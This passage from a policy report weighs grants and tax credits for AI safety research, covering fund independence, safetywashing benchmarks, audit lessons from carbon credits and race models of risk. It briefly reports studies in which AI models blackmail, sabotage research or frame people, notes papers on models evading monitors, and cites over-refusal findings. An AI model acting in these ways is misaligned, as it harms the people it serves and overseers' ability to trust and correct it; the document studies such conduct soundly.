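Critics of the British fund worry about the companies' influence over it. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* says that relying heavily on corporate partners raises questions about independence. OpenAI replies that its money does not affect the selection process and only lets the fund afford more approved projects. This is credible for the first round because OpenAI's contribution became public only when the awards did, months after applications closed.

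The rules leave more room for influence than OpenAI's reply suggests. Under UK AISI's guidance, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder can review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money. Officials hoping for another contribution might hesitate to fund research that embarrasses the company, even if nobody tells them not to. One of the expert advisers who guide the fund's research focus works at Google DeepMind, though most of the others are academics.

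A government could reduce the risk by requiring companies to commit money for several years and by having a single panel score every proposal. Under a tax credit, by contrast, the developer sets the entire agenda, subject only to the definition of safety research. Any objection to OpenAI having some influence over a fifth of a pool therefore applies more strongly to a credit that lets it direct all of the subsidized work.

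Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly for this reason. Its founders think that if their research finds only obstacles to making AI safe, they can say so more loudly from outside. They also feared that inside a company, urgent work on current models would distract them from longer-term research.

### Access to models and publication of results

Outside researchers with plenty of money may still lack access to the models they want to study. Resolution's founders expect developers to withhold some of their most capable models from general release for long periods, and to refuse access to groups without strong security. Strong security is expensive, which favors large organizations over the small academic teams that a fund like Britain's mostly supports.

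The Alignment Project offers computing credits and paid access to commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. This access is enough to test how a model behaves, but usually not to examine its internal activity. A government that pays developers directly has more leverage. It could make access for outside researchers a condition of matched funding, or count that access as part of the developer's contribution to a pool.

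In-kind contributions are hard to value. If a cloud company offers computing with a list price of $5 million that costs it $2 million to supply, a government that matches the list price contributes $5 million against the company's $2 million. Credits may also bring the company new customers. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own product, Tinker (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Those grants are for research on models whose weights anyone can download, which avoids the problem of getting access to models but excludes the closed models that the leading developers sell.

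A grant's clearest advantage over a tax credit should be publication, because officials can require it in the contract. The Alignment Project requires recipients to submit a final report to the fund, but the rules on publishing depend on the project and on who pays for it. Investors who take shares in a startup may want to keep its findings private. However, the fund receives a free worldwide license to use whatever its recipients invent, so the government could in principle share a useful method even if its inventor wanted to sell it.

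Some secrecy is reasonable, since a paper on how a model evades its monitors could help someone build a model that does so. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default after checking for that kind of danger, and a public fund could ask its recipients to do the same. Without such a rule, a government might pay the full cost of a project whose results never reach anyone who could use them.

### Can officials choose well?

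Wallsten attributes SBIR's failure to incentives that even better-informed officials would face. A program in which every project succeeds is probably funding work that was too safe to need help. But opponents in the legislature can point to each failure as waste, so officials prefer projects that are likely to succeed. Wallsten reports that in 1992 congressional auditors noticed that the Defense Department's SBIR projects reached the market less often than other agencies' projects, and asked whether the department should put more emphasis on commercial success. An official there could have earned a better review by choosing projects that needed the money less.

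AI safety research has an advantage in this respect because most of it produces no sales for officials to count. But officials may count papers instead, and favor established researchers who would have written them anyway. A shortage of experienced researchers makes this more likely, since a few well-known groups can apply to every fund. SBIR had a similar problem, with 61 of the 513 firms in Wallsten's sample each winning more than ten grants in three years.

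Expert reviewers can help. The staff who advised applicants to the Alignment Project did not sit on the final panel, so they couldn't vote for proposals they had helped to write. Israel avoided the problem by taking the choice away from officials, but large manufacturers then collected most of the money and did not clearly increase their research. A tax credit risks the same result on a larger scale.

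Israel's royalties partly correct bad funding choices. If officials mistakenly fund a profitable project, the firm repays the grant, and by 1999 repayments equaled 41% of the year's grants. For safety research, repayment works better if it depends on revenue rather than on how many people use the method, because a developer that gave a safety technique away would then owe nothing. A startup that sold the technique to banks across the country would still repay its grant.

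The Alignment Project could also test whether its grants fund research that would not otherwise happen. It turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist, and in two years someone could find out how many of those 41 went ahead with other money. If most did, the fund was probably paying for research that would have happened anyway. A low number would be less conclusive, because the panel may have rejected those proposals for being weak. To solve this problem, Wallsten recommends the economist Adam Jaffe's idea of randomly funding a few rejected proposals and randomly withholding money from a few accepted ones. With about 100 proposals, this would detect only a large effect, so the fund would need several rounds to detect a smaller one.

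## Defining AI safety research so that claims resist gaming

A tax credit for safety research has to separate that research from everything else a company does to the same model. A grant panel can turn down a proposal that doesn't look like safety research, but a tax inspector has to apply a written rule, and developers' tax advisers will look for its weak points. The existing US research credit is little help because its tests determine whether work is research, not whether it makes AI safer.

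### Why safety and capability overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that in ordinary software, making a program faster and making it more secure are fairly easy to tell apart. In AI, capability and safety are harder to separate. A more capable model causes fewer accidents, but it can do more damage in the wrong hands. Training a model on people's preferences also rewards capability, because people prefer clever answers.

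Whether a model is "safe" also depends on which harms count. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, note that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon. The skill that lets a model tutor chemistry students can also help someone hurt people. A developer could honestly describe a chemistry project as product development or, if it also looked at misuse, as safety research.

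### Testing for "safetywashing"

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. To see how easily this could happen, they tested whether safety benchmarks (standard tests that score models) measure anything besides capability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted sum of the 12 that best captured the differences between models:

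capability score of model i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

Here z_ij is model i's rescaled score on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test. The resulting capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

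| What a high score is supposed to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving helpful answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
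| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, correlations between capability tests averaged 67.5%, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. If a tax credit rewarded higher scores on ETHICS, a developer could earn it by training a bigger model.

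The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy among language models. Another, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

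A developer could therefore improve its Brier score without making its model any better at judging its own confidence.

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. They also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency, so their method doesn't cover most interpretability research. The method also classifies benchmarks rather than individual projects. A researcher might find a training technique that greatly improves a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable, even though the two usually rise together.

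### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently, and some tracked capability instead. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

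Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A credit that rewarded only refusals would therefore pay a developer even if its model refused harmless requests too.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models tested, all of which made some attempt to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

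In the same study, the correlation between R-Judge and a general knowledge test varied with the scoring measure and the models included. Among 20 models, it was 0.71 when the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted safe records alone. The correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85 in their first nine models. A developer that had to prove its benchmark was independent of capability could try several measures and sets of models, then report the weakest correlation.

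But capability only partly explains how safely a model behaves. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were generally safer when operating a computer, but some still relied on unchecked assumptions and could be manipulated. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training reduced models' vulnerability much more than one would expect from general improvements in capability. A safety credit should pay for research that produces this extra reduction.

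To measure it, a developer could train copies of one model with and without the new safety method and compare their safety and capability. Ren and colleagues say that researchers often ignore the convention of holding the model constant, but a tax authority could require them to follow it. The comparison would still be useless for projects that aren't meant to change a model, such as most evaluations.

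Correlations with capability are more useful for deciding which problems to subsidize than for judging individual claims. If models get better at something simply by becoming more capable, developers will improve it anyway, and a subsidy would mostly be a windfall. Problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable, such as sycophancy, are better candidates.

### Purpose, activity, result or expert opinion

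A law could define safety research by the researcher's purpose. That would cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but a developer could game it by stating a safety purpose on the form. Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present capability work as safety work to win grants, and note that people tend to accept anything from a safety team as safety research. Under a purpose test, a company could move an engineering team into its safety department and claim the team's whole budget. To check the stated purpose, an inspector would need documents written before the claim, such as the original project proposal and messages about who wanted the results.

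A list of activities is more predictable, but broad wording makes it easier to game. One of the eight fields proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation covers "robustness," which could include stopping a coding assistant from crashing. A developer would only have to rename that project to claim it as safety research. A list of specific problems would leave less room for this if officials kept it up to date.

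Paying for measured results avoids arguments about intentions, but developers can train their models for the test. Anthropic's experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) show how. The test put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, but this only cut the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

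Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised *people* facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well on the test, and the resulting model did better in a broader assessment of its behavior. A credit based on the test score would have paid the same for both methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

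This is also a problem for the public safety leaderboard that Arbel suggests. Arbel thinks companies couldn't reliably fake their way to the top. Officials could keep some tests secret, but they would have to keep writing new ones. A results test would also pay nothing for a study that discovers a danger.

The remaining option is to have experts certify projects, as the FDA does when it designates orphan drugs. Experts can recognize a capability project relabeled as safety research. But developers would write persuasive proposals and use the money more loosely than they had promised. Many of the best-qualified reviewers also work for the developers, used to work for them or hope to. A Harvard Belfer Center policy brief about research credits in general suggests a lighter version, in which a government agency defines the eligible research and companies get a credit based on how many researchers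 they assign to it. Counting researchers would make it harder to pad a claim with computing costs, but the credit would then do little for projects whose main expense is computing.

The most workable definition would combine a list of specific problems with expert certification. Records of a project's purpose would help auditors check whether its developer did what it promised, and test results would help officials decide which problems to keep on the list.

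### Carbon credits that nobody checked

Even a clear definition achieves little if nobody applies it before the money is paid. Section 45Q of the US tax code gives companies a credit for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. To claim the credit for storage, a company needed a site-monitoring plan approved by the Environmental Protection Agency.

In 2020 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reviewed carbon oxide credit claims for 2010–2019 at a senator's request. Its letter, which appears in Tax Notes' *TIGTA Says Numerous Improper Carbon Oxide Credits Claimed* (2020), reports that 672 taxpayers had claimed just over $1 billion and that ten of them accounted for 99.9% of it. Those ten had claimed $893.9 million, or 87% of the total, while they had no approved plan. By early 2020, the IRS had disallowed about $531 million of this.

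Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Five Fast Facts about Oversight of the 45Q Tax Credit* (2024) calls these claims fraudulent, but the inspector general's letter shows only that the companies lacked the required approval, not that they lied or that the carbon escaped. Without approved plans, though, the government had no good way to know how much carbon was still underground.

An IRS employee could have caught the mistake in an afternoon by looking up the ten big claimants on the EPA's website, where the agency published every approved plan. But the IRS's manuals had no instruction for examiners to contact the EPA, and neither agency had to share information about claims with the other. Having only a few frontier developers to audit would therefore not protect a safety credit by itself. A better safeguard would be to require a certificate number on the tax form and have the IRS automatically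 reject any claim without a valid one.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed dropping the reporting rules that the carbon credit relies on, according to Holland & Knight's *Treasury Department Releases Section 45Q Carbon Capture Sequestration Interim Guidance* (2026). The Treasury and the IRS then said that if the EPA didn't open its reporting system by June 10, 2026, an independent engineer or geologist could certify a company's storage for 2025. They later extended this stopgap until they issue new guidance, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Expands and Extends Section 45Q Subpart RR Safe Harbor*. A safety credit that depended on another agency's experts could lose them in the same way after a change of government or a budget cut.

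### A credit with review first and a fixed budget

Congress took the opposite approach in 2010 with the Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project credit, which paid up to half the cost of promising medical research. Companies had to apply, and the health department reviewed their projects. They could take the money as a grant instead of a tax credit, which helped those with no profits. The program had a budget of $1 billion and a limit of $5 million per applicant, according to the IRS's *Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project Credits and Grants*.

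The review was fast. Applications closed on July 21, 2010, and the government promised decisions by October 29, according to Taft's *Guidance for $1 Billion Tax Credit Released Under Affordable Care Act*. TIGTA's *IRS Met Requirements Concerning Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project* reports that officials processed 5,663 applications and approved 4,606 (81%). They averaged 57 applications a day, including weekends. The inspector general praised the IRS for running the program well.

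No company could collect more than the IRS had certified, and the total could not grow unchecked as it did with the orphan drug credit. But the review doesn't seem to have been very selective. One way to qualify was to show a reasonable potential to treat an unmet medical need, which is easy for a company already developing a drug. Approved projects received about $217,000 on average, far below the $5 million limit.

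The program also covered spending from 2009, although Congress didn't create it until March 2010. The money for that first year can't have caused the research it paid for, however carefully officials reviewed the projects.

### Five claims under a draft definition

Suppose the law sets four conditions:

1. The project addresses a problem on the agency's published list.
2. Before starting, the developer writes down a question it can't yet answer and how it plans to answer it.
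3. The developer claims only staff time spent on the project and computing done for it. If the project shares a computing job with other work, only the extra cost counts.
4. The developer publishes the findings or, if they are too dangerous to publish, gives them to the agency.

An imaginary developer submits claims for $100 million.

| Claim | Claimed | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | $10 million | $10 million | Pass |
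| New test for a dangerous capability | $6 million | $6 million | Pass |
| Alignment training of a commercial model | $30 million | $8 million | Split |
| Content filter | $24 million | $0 | Fail |
| Computing shared with product training | $30 million | $3 million | Split |

The interpretability study looks for signs inside a model that it is giving an answer it "knows" to be false. The study passes because detecting deception is on the list, the researchers don't know whether such signs exist, and they plan to publish. It would still pass if engineers later used its methods to make the model better at coding. If the developer lost the credit whenever safety research turned out to be useful for its products, it would have a reason to keep the results away from its product teams. A study that set out to learn why the model writes bad code would fail the first condition, even if it used the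 same methods.

The second claim is for designing a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid. To find the model's upper limit, the researchers may have to train a copy to do its best at the task, which makes that copy more dangerous. The cost of this training still counts because the aim is to measure the danger, but the certificate should forbid the developer from using the copy in a product. The researchers can publish their method and give the attack scenarios only to the agency. Running the finished test on every new model would fail the second condition because it is a routine check.

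The alignment claim is modeled on work by Kutasov and colleagues. The developer spends $8 million training experimental models on different kinds of examples to find out which ones prevent misbehavior in unfamiliar situations. This spending qualifies as research, and would even if every method had failed. The other $22 million goes to training the next commercial model with the method that worked best, along with ordinary helpfulness training. That spending does not qualify, because the developer has already answered its question and is now building a product.

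A safety method protects nobody until a developer uses it, but developers have good reason to use one that works, since few customers want an assistant that might blackmail them. Using it may also be cheap. The conversations about ethical dilemmas that worked so well for Anthropic came to only 3 million tokens, about 1/28 the size of the larger set of test-like scenarios. Most of the expense was probably in discovering what to put in them.

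The content filter scans customers' messages for attempts to misuse the model. It makes the product safer, but the $24 million is the cost of running it, which doesn't answer any open question. A separate project to invent a filter that attackers can't fool could qualify.

In the last claim, the safety team studies how a commercial model's behavior changes during a $500 million training run. The developer claims $30 million, or 6% of the run's cost, as safety spending. It would have trained the model anyway, so only the $3 million cost of saving and analyzing extra copies of the model counts. An auditor could ask what the computing bill would have been without the safety study.

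In all, the developer can claim $27 million of its $100 million in spending, so a 25% credit gives it $6.75 million. A looser definition could have covered the full $100 million, since all of it was real spending with some connection to safety, and would have cost taxpayers another $18.25 million.

### What the safeguards cost honest developers

Advance certification does the most to prevent relabeling, but the 2010 review took up to 100 days after applications closed, which is a long wait in AI research. To avoid holding up the work, the agency could let costs count from the day a developer applies if it later approves the project. Developers would still have to show their plans to outsiders, some of whom might later work for a competitor.

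Publication would let outsiders judge whether the credit was producing useful research, as Haykel argues. An honest developer would lose some of its lead over rivals, though that is partly the point of the subsidy. The exception for dangerous findings is harder to get right. If it is too narrow, developers won't claim the credit for research on the worst risks, and if it is too broad, they can withhold anything embarrassing by calling it a hazard. The agency should therefore receive every full report, decide what the developer may withhold, and review the decision after a year or two. It would need good security, because those reports would interest hackers and foreign governments.

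To keep project-level cost records, researchers have to track their hours and label their computing jobs. A large developer can automate much of this, but a ten-person startup might spend a noticeable share of its credit on accountants. Excluding costs that are hard to assign to a project makes the records easier to keep. The 2010 credit excluded the chief executive's pay, interest, rent, insurance and utilities, according to The Tax Adviser. For AI research, excluding utilities would be unfair to a developer that runs its own chips, because it would get no credit for the electricity that every experiment uses, while a developer that rents computing time would get credit for that electricity as part of the price.

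Auditing a sample of projects costs less than checking them all, but it is a weak deterrent if the only penalty is losing the credit for a false project that is caught. If a developer claims credits for 200 projects of equal size and an auditor checks 20 at random, each false project has a 10% chance of being checked, so cheating still pays on average.

The auditor could instead apply the error rate in the sample to the whole claim, as HMRC does when it estimates national losses. If 5% of the sampled spending were ineligible, the developer would lose 5% of its entire credit. A cheat would then gain nothing on average, and even a small fine would make cheating unprofitable on average. But a developer that made one honest mistake in 200 projects would lose 5% of its credit for an error of 0.5% if that project were among the 20 sampled. The developer should therefore have the right to pay for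 a larger sample.

Repayment rules work best when the event that triggers them is easy to define. Companies must repay the carbon credit if stored carbon leaks within a set period, according to Thomson Reuters' *Carbon Capture Credit Safe Harbor Creates 2025 Backup Reporting Method*. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model that causes harm after its developer claimed support for safety research on it, but honest research can fail to prevent harm. If developers had to repay whenever a model caused harm, they would avoid difficult problems and set money aside for years to cover possible repayments. It would be fairer to demand repayment only when a developer misdescribed its work, broke the conditions of its certificate or hid its findings.

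A cap on the credit limits the Treasury's losses, but false claims then reduce what honest claimants receive. Suppose the government sets aside $100 million and divides it in proportion to claims. If honest developers are entitled to the full $100 million but others submit $33 million in false claims, the honest developers get only about $75 million.

To stay within a $5 million cap on its state research credit, Hawaii refused to certify 17 to 30 companies a year in 2020–2023, according to *Sunset Provision*, a page from the tax consultancy Swanson Reed. A company that can't tell whether it will get a credit has little reason to start a project because of it. If Congress wants a cap, the agency should reserve the money when it certifies a project, so the developer knows how much it will get before hiring anyone.

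## Whether cheaper safety research would make AI safer

A credit that defines safety research tightly would at least pay for real safety research. It would make AI safer only if developers spend more on safety than they would have without the credit, the extra money buys more useful research, and that research lowers the risk from the systems they deploy.

Economists have often measured how subsidies affect research spending, but never for AI safety. Their estimates range from almost no extra spending to several dollars per dollar of subsidy. They have less often studied what the extra spending produces. Researchers have used theoretical models and a game played by volunteers to examine whether safety research makes deployed AI less risky, but there is very little data.

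### More research or higher pay

Suppose a credit leads a developer to raise its safety payroll by 20%. It could hire 20% more researchers, or it could pay the ones it has 20% more. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, expresses the problem as

E = N × w,

where E is research spending, N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay. A subsidy raises E, but if the number of trained researchers is fixed, the whole increase goes into w. One firm can still expand by outbidding another, so a subsidy may seem to work at the firms that receive it while total research stays the same.

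Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that much of US government research spending had gone into higher pay. Salaries make up most research spending, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay. During the defense build-up of 1980–1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee estimated, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). This difference makes it more likely that the spending caused the raises.

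Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30–50% too high. In the earlier example of a 20% volume-based credit, a $24 million subsidy produced $20 million of new safety spending. If that $20 million were too high by the same proportion, the government would get only $13–15 million of new research.

Higher pay also makes research more expensive for everyone who doesn't get the subsidy. With a safety credit, that would include nonprofits and universities, which normally can't use an income tax credit. If competition from developers pushed up researchers' pay by 10%, a nonprofit with a fixed payroll could afford about 9% fewer researchers. If the government also funded independent research, its grants would buy less.

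Later evidence points to a smaller effect on pay, at least at subsidized firms. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) follows Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004. A 10% increase in the share of researchers' wages covered by the tax scheme raised those wages by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. The British survey also found that companies newly eligible for relief in 2008 hired more researchers without clearly spending more on each. But those companies were a small part of the market and could have hired researchers away from other employers, which is Romer's concern.

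### Shortages of researchers and chips

Organizations dedicated to technical AI safety had only about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, although the number had been growing by about 21% a year. How much research a credit could add depends on how readily more people would join them. If a 1% rise in pay attracts e% more researchers, then roughly e ÷ (1 + e) of a small increase in payroll pays for additional people, and the rest goes to raises.

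*Defensive Hiring*, a study of US patents from 1970 to 2019, suggests that e could be low. When the average market value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in it rose by only 0.14%, and the response weakened over time. If safety researchers responded as weakly to pay, about 12% of the extra payroll would pay for additional researchers. The true share is probably higher, because the value of a patent is only a rough stand-in for pay, and a machine learning engineer can move into safety more easily than a chemist can move into electronics. This may not hold for experienced research leaders, who take years to train.

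A general research subsidy achieves little if it only moves workers between firms, but a large part of a safety credit's purpose is to move researchers from capability research to safety research. The credit could therefore work even if the total number of AI researchers were fixed. It would fail in this respect only if researchers moved from one safety team to another.

Romer recommends paying directly for more scientists, through training grants to universities and better fellowships. The United States awarded about 12,500 science and engineering doctorates in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995, and non-citizens accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Fellowships that help physicists or software engineers move into safety, and visas for those from abroad, might therefore add more research than a tax credit that lets developers compete for the same few hundred people.

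Romer acknowledges that a subsidy could also increase research by paying for more computers, but says it would then be much cheaper to subsidize only the equipment. Computing is a much larger share of costs at an AI developer than it was in most research 25 years ago. When chips are scarce, though, any extra computing for the safety team has to come from customers or capability research. As with staff, the government may want that shift.

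AI systems that do research can ease the shortage of researchers by using computing power to do work that people would otherwise do. This already seems to be happening in safety. In Anthropic's July 2026 measurements, safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI systems did themselves was about twice its share for research overall. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, especially when a study tests whether such systems can be trusted. AI labor also speeds up capability research, and if it makes both kinds of research five times as productive, safety gains no ground on capability.

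### How a subsidy changes the split between safety and performance

Additional safety research may not lower risk if developers respond by building more powerful systems. The most direct model of how subsidies affect this choice is by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. In their model, developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, according to two equations:

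performance = B × (performance computing)^β

safety odds = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety odds of 9 mean the developer is nine times as likely to avoid causing a disaster as to cause one, so the chance of disaster is 10%. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β set how quickly more computing power improves the results. The exponent θ sets how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe.

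A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. Each developer chooses the split that maximizes its expected gain after paying for its chips, given what the others do. A computer program adjusts the developers' choices in turn until none of them wants to change.

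If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of computing, its performance doubles. Its safety odds also double if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by half if θ is 2. More generally, Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller.

Their subsidy lowers the price of all computing power, while a safety credit would lower it only for safety work. The next table uses their equations to compare the two policies for two identical developers. In every row, each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster before any subsidy, α and β are 0.5, and a disaster costs each developer half as much as the prize is worth.

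| θ | Chance of disaster with 25% off all computing | Chance of disaster with 25% off safety computing | Rise in performance computing when only safety is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.3% | 7% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 11% |

The safety subsidy reduces risk in every row, even where the general subsidy increases it. But once safety is cheaper, a developer pursues more performance because it can do so at less risk to itself. If performance had stayed the same, the safety subsidy would have cut the chance of disaster to 9.1% in all three rows. At θ = 2, the increase in performance cancels about 70% of that reduction.

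If a government subsidizes one developer and not its rivals, a modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely. A huge one can make a disaster almost impossible, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can be careful without losing its lead. A huge subsidy has this effect only if the developer cares about winning and not about performance for its own sake. Few governments would want to give one company such a lead.

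An ordinary tax credit also favors developers that owe tax, because they can use it sooner. When θ is high, helping a developer that is better at turning computing power into performance generally does more for safety than helping its weaker rival. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plotted, however, subsidizing nobody was safest. When θ is low and any developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because falling further behind would push it to cut corners on safety.

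Subsidizing the more cautious developer isn't always best either. If that developer is more cautious because it believes safety is harder to achieve, it should get the subsidy when its rival is far more complacent and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If it is more cautious because it fears a disaster more, subsidizing the less cautious developer is often better, because that developer can then afford more safety and the cautious one won't cut corners as much to keep up.

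Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The model has a single round of decisions, computing power is its only input, and no developers enter or leave the race. Nobody knows the real value of θ, so the model can show what a subsidy's effect depends on but not how large the effect would be.

### Safer methods and faster deployment

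The rise in performance in the table is an example of what economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely canceled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell suggests in *notes on risk compensation* that something similar may have happened in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more reliable, which may have made some developers comfortable releasing more powerful ones.

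Trammell shows that this can happen even without competition. In a simple model, one developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S).

The developer maximizes P × (C + k), where k is how much it prefers life without the system to a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is less than k.

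If k is 1 and S is 2, the developer deploys a system with C = 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 61%. Doubling the safety work to 4 would raise that chance to 78% if the developer changed nothing. But the developer responds by tripling C to 3, and the chance falls to 47%.

But suppose 3 is the most capable system anyone can build or sell. Doubling the safety work again, to 8, then leaves C at 3 and raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to 69%. Aviation has followed this pattern. Almost nobody would fly if planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flight popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

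Whether safety research backfires thus depends on how much developers are holding back because of safety concerns. One reader replied to Trammell that developers were hardly holding back at all, so safety work was simply beneficial. Trammell largely agreed, but expected this to change as systems became more dangerous. If developers hold back their most capable models, a new safety method could lead them to release those models sooner.

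*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, extends the argument with the example of a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. Likewise, safety measures could delay an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to do far more damage. The conclusion follows only if a failure is bound to happen and the extra time doesn't help anyone prevent it or limit the harm. Much alignment research aims to make such a failure avoidable.

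Competition may make risk compensation worse, but it need not cancel the whole benefit of cheaper safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the changes in risk are more informative than the levels.

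If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 63% as long as developers keep the same pace. But they speed up, because a delay now removes less risk. Developers raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger productivity gains that Gan tested, this speedup cancelled 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

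*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests a less favorable possibility. In its model, two companies compete while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. The paper studies a pattern in which the leader advances a chosen distance past the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or the rival company catches up. If a subsidy made the threshold rise faster and the leader kept the same distance from it, the pauses would get shorter and the danger might not change. The paper doesn't test this, because it takes the rate of safety progress as given.

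### Why better methods can still reduce risk

A developer that won't slow down may still adopt a safety method that requires little sacrifice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a responsible developer with a less careful competitor a year behind. The developer believes it can't delay for long, so it will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Better methods give it more safety for the same loss of usefulness, which makes its system less dangerous at any given level of capability.

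This is a good reply to the claim that safety research is pointless, but it doesn't rule out risk compensation, since the developer may go on to build more capable models. The two arguments are easiest to reconcile in the short run, because a method that works on models already in use lowers risk at once, while building a more powerful model takes time.

Trammell's model suggests favoring research that greatly improves the safety of systems developers would deploy anyway, but does less for systems they are holding back out of caution. Evaluations may be less likely to backfire, because a test that reveals a danger gives a developer reason to be more careful, though a reassuring result could make the developer less careful. A government could also combine the subsidy with a limit on capability or on the pace of development, so that developers couldn't use the added safety to go faster.

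Redwood Research also explains that its argument fails when a developer adopts safety measures to satisfy employees, regulators or the public, because the developer will choose the measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. A tax credit could create the same problem by encouraging projects that are easy to certify. The agency's list of eligible problems would then affect safety as much as the rate of the credit.

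Subsidized research can also replace other people's safety work. In Tsoy's model, a business adds its own safety training to whatever its AI supplier has done, and accidents depend on the total. If the business pays a flat fee for the AI, it aims for the same total however much the supplier contributes, so a little more training by the supplier lets the business do less and leaves customers no safer. Further training by the supplier reduces accidents only once the supplier does so much that the business stops adding its own. This is another reason to subsidize methods that businesses couldn't develop themselves.

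### Does the subsidy pay for capability research?

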